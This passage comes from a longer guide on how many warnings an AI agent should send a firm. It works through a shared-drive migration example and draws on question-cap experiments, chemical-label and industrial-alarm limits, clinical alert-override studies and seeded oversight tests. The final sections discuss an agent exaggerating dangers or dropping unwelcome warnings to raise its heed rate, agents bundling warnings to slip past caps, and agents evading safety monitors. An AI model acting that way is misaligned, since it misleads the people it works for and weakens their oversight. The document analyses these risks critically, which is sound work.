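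Experience also doesn't reliably show whether someone knows about a risk. Utah's Supreme Court, in a decision published by Justia, left open whether users of a police vest would find it obvious that the vest wouldn't stop certain high-velocity ammunition. A police officer might know a lot about guns and still not know that. An agent should therefore base k on what the person who will read the warning knows about this particular risk. For example, a temporary administrator may never have run a migration, even if the firm's usual administrator has run ten.

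Finally, the person who knows about a risk may not be the one it threatens. In *McConnell v. Cosco*, also reproduced by Open Casebook, a highchair had labels with instructions to strap children in and not to leave them unattended. A babysitter left an eleven-month-old boy in the chair, unstrapped, for several minutes. His neck caught on the tray, and he suffered severe brain damage. The boy could not protect himself from the danger that the babysitter could read about on the labels. The judge allowed the family's claims about the chair's design and warnings to continue.

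Courts differ on whose knowledge counts. In *Cotton*, the gas supplier could rely on an informed employer, but New York's highest court said in *Liriano* that whether a warning is needed depends on what the injured person knew. The agent can leave out the warning about the personnel folder if it sees that someone has arranged to lock the folder during the move. If the manager knows about the risk but has done nothing, repeating the warning may not help much, and the agent should keep the folder closed until someone has checked who can open it.

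## How many warnings should an agent give, and in what order?

Once the agent drops the flag about the 30-day bin, five flags about the shared drive remain. Each would be worth more than the $10 of attention it takes if the firm read it on its own. But the firm will read them together, and each added warning may make the firm less likely to take in the others. The agent has to decide how far down the list to go.

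### The rule for one more warning

Suppose the agent's message already contains at least one warning. Adding another is worth the value of the new warning multiplied by the chance that the firm heeds it. In return, the firm spends more attention and heeds the existing warnings less often. The agent should add the warning only if

h′ × v > c + (h − h′) × S

- v is the value of the new warning if the firm heeds it, which for the broken links is $240.
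- S is the combined value of the warnings already in the message.
- h is the heed rate before the agent adds the new warning, and h′ is the heed rate afterwards.
- c is the cost of attention, again $10.

The last term, (h − h′) × S, is the loss from dilution. It grows with the value of what is already in the message, so adding a minor warning does the most harm when the message already contains an important one.

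The table applies the rule to the five flags, starting with the most valuable. It assumes that the firm heeds a single warning 80% of the time and that each further warning multiplies the heed rate by 0.9. The last two columns repeat the calculation with a multiplier of 0.95 and with no dilution. All these rates are invented.

| Message contains | Heed rate at 0.9 | Value if heeded | Net value at 0.9 | Net value at 0.95 | Net value, no dilution |
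|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract history | 0.80 | $1,800 | $1,430 | $1,430 | $1,430 |
| + personnel folder | 0.72 | $2,880 | **$2,054** | $2,169 | $2,284 |
| + client links | 0.65 | $3,120 | $1,992 | **$2,223** | $2,466 |
| + outage | 0.58 | $3,145 | $1,794 | $2,117 | $2,476 |
| + file dates | 0.52 | $3,165 | $1,611 | $2,012 | **$2,482** |

With a multiplier of 0.9, the agent should send two warnings. A third, about the links, would add about $156 (0.648 × $240). But it would also lower the heed rate for the first two from 0.72 to 0.648, which loses $207, and it would use another $10 of attention. The message would be worth $62 less. The simple $10 threshold let every warning through because it left out the dilution of earlier warnings, which is almost all of the cost.

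With a multiplier of 0.95, three warnings are best, and with no dilution the agent should send all five. The right cap therefore depends on the dilution rate, which has to be measured because the flags alone aren't enough to work it out.

A rough measurement of the multiplier would be enough to decide whether to include each warning except the one about the links, which depends on a precise estimate. Two warnings are best for any multiplier between about 0.63 and 0.93, and three are best from there up to about 0.996. The outage belongs on the list only if an extra warning reduces the effect of the others by less than half a percent. Ancker and colleagues found a 30% fall per extra reminder, which would make the multiplier 0.7. That figure is only a loose guide, but it falls within the range where two warnings are best.

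Being wrong about the links also loses little value. At 0.9, sending three warnings instead of two loses 3% of the value, while sending all five loses more than a fifth and sending only the first loses 30%.

The best number also depends on how many flags there are and what each is worth. A cap of two is right for the shared drive migration, which has two valuable flags and three minor ones, but the firm shouldn't adopt it for every job. If an agent had a dozen flags worth $1,000 each, with the same heed rates, it should send nine, and a cap of two would give up more than half the possible value.

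The agent can usually work down the list and stop at the first flag that fails. Each flag is worth less than the one above it, and the value already at risk keeps growing, so every later flag fails too. This shortcut depends on each added warning diluting the others at a steady rate. If the second warning turns a single sentence into a list and cuts the heed rate from 0.8 to 0.48, but further warnings don't lower it any more, two warnings would be worth $1,362, less than the $1,430 for one, while three would be worth $1,468. An agent that stopped at the first failure would give one warning when three would be worth more. With only five flags, the agent can calculate all the totals instead.

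### Which warning goes first

The agent can rank warnings by value because the rule assumes they are all equally distracting. If any second warning lowers the heed rate to 0.72, choosing the most valuable one doesn't lower it further. A warning that takes as long to read as two others should count as two.

So far, the order of the lines within the message has made no difference, because the firm heeds every line at the same rate. Real readers may start at the top and stop when they lose interest. Suppose the manager takes in the first line 80% of the time, the second 72%, the third 65% and so on, whatever comes below. Adding a line at the bottom then doesn't make the manager less likely to take in the lines above it. All five warnings are worth including, even the one about file dates, which is worth only 50 cents more than it costs.

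For this reader, the five warnings are worth about $2,348 if the most valuable comes first and about $1,714 if it comes last. Whether minor warnings belong in the message depends on which of the two models is used, but under both the agent can safely put the contract history at the top.

Most readers probably combine the two. A long list of minor warnings at the end of a message may take little attention from the first line today but still make the manager slower to open the agent's next message.

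### Testing a cap on questions

*Ask Less, Ask Better* applies this kind of cap to questions, as an "interruption budget". The main test used the same eight models and simulated customers as the test of stored answers described earlier, on 382 tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and shopping. Agents could ask questions either without limit or at most one, two or three times. Once an agent reached its cap, the software blocked further questions and told it to continue with what it knew.

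Attention cost, the measure of burden in that test, is one unit per question plus the penalties. The researchers also compared each agent's score with its score when it couldn't ask any questions.

| Cap | Fall in attention cost | Share of asking's benefit kept | Fall in attention cost if mandatory exchanges also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 49% | 38% |
| Two questions | 52% | 71% | 27% |
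| Three questions | 36% | 80% | 17% |

The third column is a better guide to how much a cap lowers scores than the abstract's more flattering figure, which has capped agents keeping 86–94% of their total score. Agents scored about 35 out of 100 without asking anything and 49 with unlimited questions, so most of the total never depended on asking.

The last column matters because the cap didn't apply to exchanges required by the customer-service rules, such as checking a customer's identity or confirming a change. Per session, uncapped agents sent 2.8 optional questions and 3.4 of these mandatory requests. A user who has to answer both kinds would notice a much smaller saving.

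Telling the agents to ask sparingly, without a cap, reduced the attention they used by only 16%. The researchers also tested a value threshold, where the agent estimated how much a clarifying question would reduce its uncertainty about the customer's needs and asked if the estimate was high enough. This didn't reduce attention use, partly because most questions passed and the check didn't cover some kinds. On three of the models, they tried a stricter version that checked every question. It cut questions from 3.4 to 1.7 per session, but the agents scored about four points lower than capped agents that used the same amount of attention. An agent that judges each warning separately could fail in the same way, by finding nearly all of them worthwhile.

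The right cap on questions varied with the task. In shopping, one question kept 93% of the benefit, because a shopper could reveal several preferences in one reply. In the other three areas, one question kept only 20–35%. In a separate research task, where the user held 2 to 20 hidden clues, caps of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by just 16%.

The best number of questions also varied with the model. On telecom support without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When the researchers valued a unit of attention at three points of score, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. This is a good argument for giving a larger budget to an agent with better judgement, though in this test setting a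 separate cap for each model was little better than using the best shared cap.

An agent can also treat a stated cap as a quota. In shopping tasks, agents with a cap of three questions used 10% more attention than agents with no cap. The cap itself can only block questions, so the researchers attribute the increase to the prompt, which told agents how many they could ask. Designers who tell an agent it may send two warnings should also tell it that it doesn't have to send any.

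These results apply only partly to warnings. The simulated customers answered a fifth question as carefully as the first, so the experiment measured what an agent loses by asking less but couldn't measure dilution, which is the reason for capping warnings. Skipping a warning can also do more harm than skipping a question, since the agent may destroy the only copy of a contract rather than buy the wrong milk.

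In a smaller test with people, two annotators read pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions and chose the more tiring one. Excluding ties, they chose the conversation with the higher attention cost 75% of the time. The usefulness of the questions accounted for almost all of this result, and their length predicted the choice little better than chance. Two people reading transcripts is weak evidence, but it suggests that a pointless warning may lose the agent more goodwill than a long one.

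### Caps in law and industry

EU law limits the precautionary statements on a chemical label, which tell people how to avoid or reduce harm. Under the rule reproduced in REACH Online's *Article 28*, a label may carry no more than six, "unless necessary to reflect the nature and the severity of the hazards". Suppliers must first leave out any that are clearly redundant or unnecessary for the particular product and packaging. It is sensible to remove useless statements before counting the rest.

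Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) uses this exception in *The design of a label*, which explains the rules with a sample label for a one-litre container. The label has eight precautionary statements, two more than the cap, and the institute says the severity of the hazards justifies them. Six is therefore a default that a supplier must have a reason to exceed.

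Article 28 also doesn't explain why the number is six. As the shared drive example shows, the best number depends on the value of each warning and how much each added warning dilutes the rest, and both must vary enormously between bleach and an industrial solvent. A fixed number is still useful because a supplier can follow it and an inspector can check it. Neither could easily verify that a seventh statement helped more than it weakened the other six.

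US drug labeling rules instead limit the length of a summary. FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006) describes labels that had grown longer and more complex, which made it harder for doctors to find the most critical information. FDA's remedy was a summary called Highlights, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling* (2012) requires at the start of the labeling for the prescription drugs it covers. RAPS's *Essentials of Healthcare Product Labeling*, a textbook from a society of regulatory professionals, gives the limit as half a page. A company can get a waiver for a longer summary, for example if its drug has extensive warnings.

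Highlights summarizes the full label without replacing it, and each part refers the doctor to the matching section for details. An agent could likewise put two warnings in its message and link to the full list of flags. The firm would then read only those two warnings, and anyone who wanted to know about file dates could follow the link. But very few people heed a warning behind a link unless they are looking for it, so the contract history should still go in the message itself.

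Both kinds of label limit what appears on one product. Control room operators in refineries and power stations face a problem closer to an agent's, because alarms arrive all day. *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*, from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, describes how too many alarms can cause failures by overloading the operator.

IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects alarm targets from the guide EEMUA 191, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. In steady operation, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two in that time is poor. When something goes wrong, the operator should get at most ten in any ten minutes. About 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The current figures may differ, because the paper used the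 third edition of EEMUA 191 and EEMUA published a fourth, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024.

Unlike the six statements on a chemical label, the figure of one alarm per ten minutes has a stated reason. The Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the plant respond. This method limits warnings to the number a person can deal with properly in the time available, so nobody needs to know the rate of dilution. If checking a folder's access settings takes a manager 20 minutes and the manager has an hour a day for the agent, the manager can handle at most three such warnings a day.

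A useful limit on an agent's warnings needs both a long-run rate and a ceiling for busy periods. Operators barely need alarms while a plant is stable, as the Safety Centre points out, and most alarm systems fail during an upset, when operators need them most. A firm's agent could fail in the same way if it sends one warning a day for a month and 30 during a migration, yet its monthly average would look excellent.

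Plants have also struggled to meet these targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendation of 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Peaks ranged from 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes, against a recommended ten. A target, like the instruction to ask sparingly, has little effect unless something enforces it.

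Enforcing a ten-alarm limit by blocking the eleventh alarm would be dangerous in an emergency. The Safety Centre recommends first fixing "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. Fixing a few of these can remove a large part of the load. If the firm's agent warns about changed file dates on every job, dropping that warning would free up attention, and no one would have to rank it against the others each time.

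The priority split applies to agents too. If an agent marks a third of its warnings as urgent, the firm can't tell which to read first. By the earlier figures, two of the six original flags justified an interruption, which is far above 5%. That share may be right for a risky migration, but a similar share over a month of routine work would mean that the firm's work is unusually dangerous or that the agent is prioritizing badly.

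### Sharing a limit across jobs

A cap of two warnings per job still allows 40 warnings in a day of 20 jobs. The control-room targets avoid this by limiting alarms per operator console, however many machines set them off. Likewise, a firm with five agents should set one limit on the warnings each person receives from all five combined.

Under a daily limit, the agent also has to decide whether to use a warning before it knows what it will find later that day. It may use its last one on broken links at eleven and have none left for a lost contract at three, but if it saves them all for the afternoon, the morning's jobs will have finished without a warning.

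One solution is to replace the daily limit with a minimum dollar value. Suppose the manager can handle ten warnings a day, and the agent's records show that the tenth most valuable flag on a typical day is worth $250. The agent can then send any flag worth more than $250 as soon as it arises. On the shared drive, it would flag the contract history and the personnel folder but not the links, which are valued at $240. The one-more-warning rule gives the same result with a multiplier of 0.9. The agent would send fewer than ten warnings on a quiet day and more on a bad one, so the firm would have to decide whether to exempt the extra warnings from the cap.

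The firm can test such a price on the agent's past flags before adopting it, much as the Safety Centre suggests that plants test proposed changes on the past month's or year's alarms. It can try prices of $100, $250 and $500 and read the warnings each would have left out.

### Warning at the planning stage

An agent can also reduce interruptions by putting all its warnings in the plan, so that the firm has to stop only once. At the earlier figure of $100 per interruption, warning about the contract history and the personnel folder in the same message saves $100. Collecting the warnings also lets the agent compare them. And because work hasn't started, the firm still has all its options, including a different provider.

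People seem to look at plans more critically than at permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual permission prompts, but these figures come from ordinary use, not a controlled comparison. A user may reject a plan because the approach is clumsy rather than dangerous. A permission prompt usually concerns one routine command, and rejecting it holds up work the user has already agreed to. Plans probably also appear less often, so users have had less chance to get tired of them. The figures show that users make a real decision about plans more often than about prompts, but not that moving a warning from a prompt into a plan would make people heed it.

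The evidence is better on when to check during the work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise AI agents. When the final result looked wrong, participants usually went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step was no better, and one said they would rather do the job themselves.

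Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a calculation. For each point where the agent could pause, they add the time the user would spend checking to the expected time to find a mistake and redo the later steps. They then choose the set of pauses with the lowest total. Less reliable or slower steps justify more frequent checks.

Whether a check partway through a job saves time depends on where the mistake occurs. Suppose a job has ten steps of 20 seconds each. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. A check after step 5 cuts this to four steps, or 80 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 9, the check after step 5 doesn't help, because the user still finds the mistake only at the end.

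The researchers then compared the calculated pauses with a single check at the end, using 48 people and three simulated tasks: filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing a cooking game. Each person tried both methods. With the pauses, tasks took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, a saving of 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The saving depended on where the mistake occurred, as the simple case suggests. It was about 29% for early mistakes and 2% for those in the middle, but the pauses made tasks with late mistakes 4.5% slower.

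The agents in the study were much less reliable than a firm would want. The researchers set the chance of getting each step right between 87.5% and 93%, so an agent would finish a task without a mistake only about a third of the time. A more reliable agent would need fewer pauses. Participants also faced a mistake in six of their seven trials and finished in about 15 minutes. They had good reason to stay alert, so the study can't show how carefully people would check after a month with almost no mistakes.

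The calculation also measures only time. It assumes that the agent can always redo the faulty step, which isn't true once the contract history is gone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions include factors other than time and require a check before high-stakes actions. For the migration, a pause just before the firm loses the old versions would be far more useful than one placed only to save time.

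Still, the results support warning early. Zhou and colleagues argue that early errors often come from misunderstood goals, and they propose that agents present a structured plan for review before starting. They didn't test this proposal, but it extends the same logic, because a problem the firm catches in the plan requires no rework.

Putting every warning in the plan has two drawbacks. First, a longer message takes more effort to check. When participants in the study checked partway through, each check took 38% less time than a check of the whole task, because they had to consider only the latest steps. Second, the agent doesn't know every danger at the start. Halfway through the migration, it might discover that the new provider rejects some of the firm's files. If it has already used all its warnings in the plan, it will have no room for one about a problem nobody could have foreseen.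 It should therefore put the most valuable known warnings in the plan and reserve some for later discoveries.

### Bundling and what to count

Grouping also makes a cap easy to get around. If the firm allows two messages per job, the agent can put five warnings in each, and the manager still has ten to read.

The agents in *Ask Less, Ask Better* did some of this bundling. The cap applied to messages, and a message could contain several questions. Without a cap, 52.5% of the agents' messages contained more than one question; with a cap of one message, 64.1% did. The cap still cut the number of separate questions by 68%, almost as much as the 70% cut in messages. These agents had no training that rewarded them for fitting more into a message. An agent trained under a cap might learn to bundle much more.

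EU chemical labelling rules openly allow something similar. BAuA notes that a combined precautionary statement counts as one of the six. Combining can help the reader when the instructions belong together, such as the first and next steps after a splash in the eyes. But the rule would also let a supplier fit more advice within the limit without making the label easier to read.

If a cap counted sentences, an agent could meet it by writing vaguely, which would be even less useful. "The migration may affect file history, permissions, links and dates" mentions four of the five flags in one sentence, but a manager who read it would not learn that the contract versions will disappear for good or that someone can save them first.

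It is better to count warnings by the number of decisions the firm has to make. If a full backup of the old drive would preserve both the contract history and the original file dates, the agent can recommend it for both reasons and count that as one warning, because the firm has only one decision to make. The personnel folder needs a separate decision about who should have access, so it counts as a second warning even if the agent mentions it in the same sentence.

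## How can the agent tell whether its warnings work?

The best number of warnings depends on the heed rate, which an agent can't observe directly. If the manager clicks "continue" under a warning about the contract history, he or she may have read it and accepted the loss, or may never have looked at it. The agent can record only outward signs, all of which are incomplete.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
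|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | How often the principal says yes | Whether the rejected actions were the dangerous ones |
| Override rate | How often the principal proceeds despite a warning | Whether proceeding was right |
| Reading time | How long the warning stays on screen | Whether anyone was reading it |
| Changes to the plan | What the principal alters after a warning | Warnings the principal considered and rightly set aside |
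| Harm afterwards | Losses that follow an ignored warning | Losses that come later or that nobody traces to the action |

The time a warning stays open is most informative when it is very short. At 240 words a minute, a 40-word warning takes ten seconds to read, so a manager who dismisses it after one second can't have read it all. If it stays open for ten minutes, the manager may have been away from the desk.

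A change to the plan is better evidence. If the manager exports the old contract versions soon after the warning, it probably worked. But a false alarm can also change the plan, for example by leading the manager to cancel a safe migration.

The warnings are supposed to prevent harm, but researchers seldom measure it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts that doctors had overridden, and only five of those studies looked at harm to patients.

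### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Careful people approve nearly everything if nearly everything is safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are ignoring warnings. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. But suppose an agent sends 1,000 prompts and five are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those five and approves 99.5%, only half a percentage point less than someone who approves everything without looking. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, rejects fewer than one on average and approves about 99.9%.

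On these figures, a 97% approval rate is lower than the perfect reviewer's. It means 30 rejections, of which at most five can be of dangerous commands. The user might have rejected the others because they seemed clumsy or were no longer needed. A reviewer who rejects all five dangerous commands and 25 harmless ones has the same approval rate as one who rejects 30 harmless commands and approves all five dangerous ones.

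If d is the share of prompts that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous prompts the reviewer stops, and f the share of harmless prompts the reviewer rejects, then

approval rate = 1 − d × s − (1 − d) × f

The approval rate is one number that depends on three unknowns. The firm most wants to know s, but s barely affects the approval rate when dangerous prompts are rare.

Approval rates can also mislead when a firm compares its staff. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt agents more often. A firm should also count how often people stop or redirect the agent, because approvals alone would make these users look as if they had stopped supervising.

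The rate also depends on which actions reach the person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed each action approved 96 of the 238 that overreached (40%), while participants who had written permission policies approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. The policy writers saw only the actions their policies referred to them, so the gap doesn't prove that writing a policy made anyone less careful.

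The participants who reviewed each action therefore stopped 60% of overreach, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks and actions differed, so a firm can't assume either rate applies to its own manager.

### What an override shows

When a principal overrides a warning, either the principal or the warning may be wrong. In medicine, researchers have reviewed patients' records to find out which.

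In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate varied by type of alert, from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

Poly and colleagues report that inappropriate overrides increased adverse drug events in all five studies that looked at harm, three of them in intensive care.

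Even people who override many warnings are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 providers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 put patients at greater risk of problems such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure, so it would be just as wrong to assume that the providers were always right.

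In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), Park, Chae and colleagues judged 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department and, separately, the doctor's response to each.

| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert not relevant | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The doctors responded appropriately to 92.4% of the 382 alerts, but only 28 of the alerts were relevant. If ignoring an irrelevant alert is always right, a doctor who ignored every alert would have been right 92.7% of the time. The first row is more informative because it shows that the doctors ignored 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. A firm that judged its manager by the share of correct responses could miss the same problem.

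These proportions won't hold everywhere. Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and their reviewers often disagreed at first, especially about the doctors' responses.

Studies at the same hospital also show how much an automatic log can differ from what people did. The hospital's alerts appear as a line of text under the prescription, with no pop-up and nothing to click. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used logs of 2.7 million alerts to 993 doctors and found that the doctors overrode 61.9%. Park and colleagues read the patients' records and found an override rate of 92.9%. Park and colleagues' choice of drugs explains some of the difference, and the hospital had also switched to another alert database.

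But many doctors had removed a drug after an alert and then ordered it again within 48 hours. Doctors appeared to heed 182 of the 382 alerts in the log, but they had actually overridden at least 155 of those 182. An agent could likewise count a warning as heeded when the manager tells it to leave the personnel folder alone and then moves the folder by hand the next morning. It should check what eventually happened as well as what the manager answered.

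The agent can also ask users why they override its warnings. *Why do users override alerts?* uses a language model to summarise the comments clinicians leave when they override alerts. Some have valid reasons, such as an irrelevant alert or one that came at a bad time. The remedy depends on the reason. If a user says "We have our own copies", the agent can drop the warning about contract history, but if the user says "not during the client call", it should pick another moment. Explaining takes effort, though, and people often skip it. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of alerts, and for 37.7% the records gave no reason.

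### Seeded tests

A firm can measure s, the share of dangers its staff stop, by placing known dangers among the real requests and counting how many the staff catch. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends such seeded tests. The test items can be invented failures, outputs known to be bad, or replays of near misses.

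For an invented item, the tester already knows the right answer. For a past case, someone first works out the right answer with plenty of time, and the firm then compares it with what staff decide under their normal workload. The difference indicates how many failures of a known kind get through. Seeded tests can't measure failures that nobody has thought of.

On the shared drive, test software might insert a step that would share the payroll folder through a public link. If the manager approves it, the software records a miss and doesn't run the step. The firm could attach a warning to a random half of these approval requests and leave the other half without one. The difference in catch rates between the two halves would show how much the warning adds, which none of the measures in the first table can show.

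Estimating one person's catch rate accurately takes many test items. If a manager catches 10 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73% (a 95% confidence interval). At one test a week, those 20 take nearly five months, and the manager's habits may change in the meantime. Pooling results across staff gives the firm a usable average sooner, but it won't identify who has stopped reading.

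Reid and colleagues would track the seeded detection rate alongside several measures of a reviewer's load:

- how long requests wait in the queue
- how many the reviewer approves per hour
- how long the reviewer spends on each
- how often the reviewer escalates or overrides

They advise setting a maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and period. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Detection and approvals per hour are more useful when measured together. If detection falls as approvals rise, the reviewer probably has too much to do. If detection is low even in a quiet week, the warnings may be hard to understand, and sending fewer won't help much.

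Reid and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished job, why it happened, and where someone could have stepped in. A manager who approved the migration but can't say which files it deleted didn't understand the request, even if the window was open for a long time.

### Consent and trust

A seeded test deceives the person who takes it, which is a particular problem for an agent because its warnings are useful only if the principal believes them. Suppose the firm receives two real warnings about serious harm each month, and the tests add one fake warning a week. About two-thirds of the serious warnings are then fake, and a manager who works this out has good reason to treat the next one as a test.

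The firm should therefore agree to the tests beforehand and keep them rarer than real warnings. Separate software should plant them, so that the agent never tells its principal something false. That software should reveal each test as soon as the person has responded. Tests also take up attention, so they should count against the warning budget.

Even if the firm has consented to the tests, its employees should know that tests happen, though not necessarily when, and what the firm will do with the results. A manager who could be disciplined for missing a test may start rejecting everything unfamiliar, which would improve the catch rate but hold up ordinary work. Counting the harmless actions that staff reject would reveal this.

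An announced test session that replays old cases avoids the deception. But people who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the result is best read as an upper limit on how well they do in ordinary work.

### Retiring warnings that people ignore

A firm with some of these measurements can use them to remove poor warnings. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville did this in 2020 with a programme called Clickbusters, which McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022) describe in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*. The hospital had 419 alerts that fired 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of all alerts, and 9.1% of those that interrupted them.

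The organisers used firing and acceptance rates to choose which alerts to examine, but not to decide what to do with those alerts. Volunteers, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, followed ten steps for each alert. They checked why it fired and who received it, read the comments people left when overriding it, reviewed the medical evidence, and asked frequent recipients what they thought of it. Any change then went through the hospital's usual approval and testing.

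In two rounds of about three months, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They turned off 10, changed 42 and left 32 as they were. One change replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the reading in the patient's chart. Alerts fired 71,227 fewer times a week, a drop of about 15%. More than half of that drop, 40,813, came from a single unnecessary alert about chronic care management. A firm that wants fewer warnings should probably start by looking for an unnecessary one that fires very often.

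McCoy and colleagues adjusted the figures for changes in how often the unchanged alerts fired, because the programme overlapped with the pandemic. They report how often alerts fired, but not whether clinicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts or whether fewer patients came to harm. The programme also gave a prize for the most clicks removed, which could tempt someone to remove a useful alert, although the normal approval process offered some protection.

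An alert that one hospital can safely retire may still be needed at another. Poly and colleagues suggest first retiring the types of alert whose overrides reviewers mostly found appropriate, including allergy alerts. But at the two Saudi hospitals, allergy alerts were among those that clinicians most often overrode wrongly, which could expose patients to reactions ranging from hives to anaphylactic shock. Similarly, a developer who removes an agent's warnings about broken links for every customer may remove warnings that some customers need.

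The review also has to continue. At the Seoul hospital, Cha and colleagues found that overrides began to rise more steeply after about 12 months, even though the alerts never interrupted anyone. Doctors' override rates were on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months of the study than in the first 12, and the increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. The doctors may have grown tired of the alerts or learned which ones were useless. Cha and colleagues didn't assess whether the overrides were appropriate, so their results don't show which explanation is right. A firm that tested warnings that don't interrupt for three months and then stopped measuring could miss a similar change.

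Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviews all its alerts at least once every two years, according to its news service (VUMC, 2022). An agent could set an expiry date for each of its rules about when to warn or stay silent, and someone would have to renew the rule after that date.

Software can help find warnings to retire. In another Vanderbilt project, *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, a model learned from clinicians' responses, including overrides, which conditions made an alert likely to fail, and turned those conditions into readable rules. Experts then reviewed the rules, and the ones they accepted could have eliminated 9.3% of alert firings. Reviewers working by hand had already found some of the same improvements.

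### When the agent adapts to its principal

Without consulting experts, an agent could stop giving the warnings its principal keeps ignoring. Hospitals have tried software that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and suppresses some of them accordingly. Alruwaili and colleagues say such software has looked feasible at single sites, but no randomised trial across several sites has tested whether it reduces harm to patients.

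The agent may give the fewest warnings to the person who needs them most. A careful manager would get all three warnings, but if a manager clicks through everything, the agent will lower its estimate of q, the chance that a warning works. The warning about the outage fails the earlier $10 test once q drops below 1 in 5, the one about client links below 1 in 30, and the one about contract history below 1 in 200.

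A warning nobody reads is wasted, as the formula implies. But the firm can still expect to lose $2,000 from the missing contract history, whether or not the manager reads the warning. With an expected loss that large, a low q is a reason to try something else, such as telling a colleague, pausing the job or saving the old versions first.

The manager's clicks may not express a preference. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving, rather than growing trust. An agent that treats a month of hurried approvals as a settled wish for silence will withhold the warning in less busy months too. It also stops collecting evidence, because the manager can't respond to a warning the agent doesn't send. The agent would have to send the warning again occasionally, or have someone audit the warnings it suppressed, to discover its mistake.

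An attacker could also exploit an agent that learns from dismissals by triggering trivial flags until the manager grew impatient and dismissed them, so that the agent learned to stop warning about that kind of risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out with approval requests.

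### Harms too rare to learn from

If the manager ignores 20 warnings about contract history and nothing bad happens, the agent still has far too few cases to conclude that the warnings are pointless. If each ignored warning leads to harm with probability x, the chance of seeing no harm in 20 independent cases is (1 − x)²⁰. That chance is still 5% when x is 14%. A common shortcut for estimating this value of x, dividing three by the number of cases, gives 15%. So with 95% confidence, the agent can rule out only harm rates above roughly 15%.

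That doesn't help with the contract history, where a $10 warning was worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeded 1 in 2,000. To show that the chance was lower than that, the agent would need about 6,000 ignored warnings in a row without harm, which would take 115 years at one a week. A developer could collect that many cases from thousands of customers, but losing old contracts carries a different risk for a law firm than for a bakery.

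Delay weakens the evidence further. The firm may not need an earlier draft until a client sues three years later. An agent that checks after a month will record "no harm" for a loss that has already become permanent. Feedback is much more useful for frequent, visible problems such as broken links, where clients may complain the same day. For rare and severe harms, the agent needs to base its estimate on other information, such as the provider's documentation or the value of the contracts.

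### Rewarding the agent for being heeded

A developer might train an agent to raise its heed rate, hoping for clearer and better-chosen warnings, but the agent could get the same reward by exaggerating. "The personnel folder may become visible to staff" is accurate, but "this migration will expose your employees' private records" is more likely to stop the manager. The agent could also favour warnings that people readily accept, such as a suggestion to run the job on Saturday, and leave out unwelcome ones, such as a warning about a plan the manager has already defended to the board.

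At first the measurements would look good, because the manager would change more plans and override fewer warnings. But when the exaggerated dangers kept failing to appear, the manager would have reason to distrust the accurate warnings too.

For a related problem, Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep safety monitors' scores out of any reward or training signal for the agents, so that the agents have no incentive to evade oversight. By the same reasoning, a developer can use the heed rate to study an agent's warnings without using it to reward the agent.

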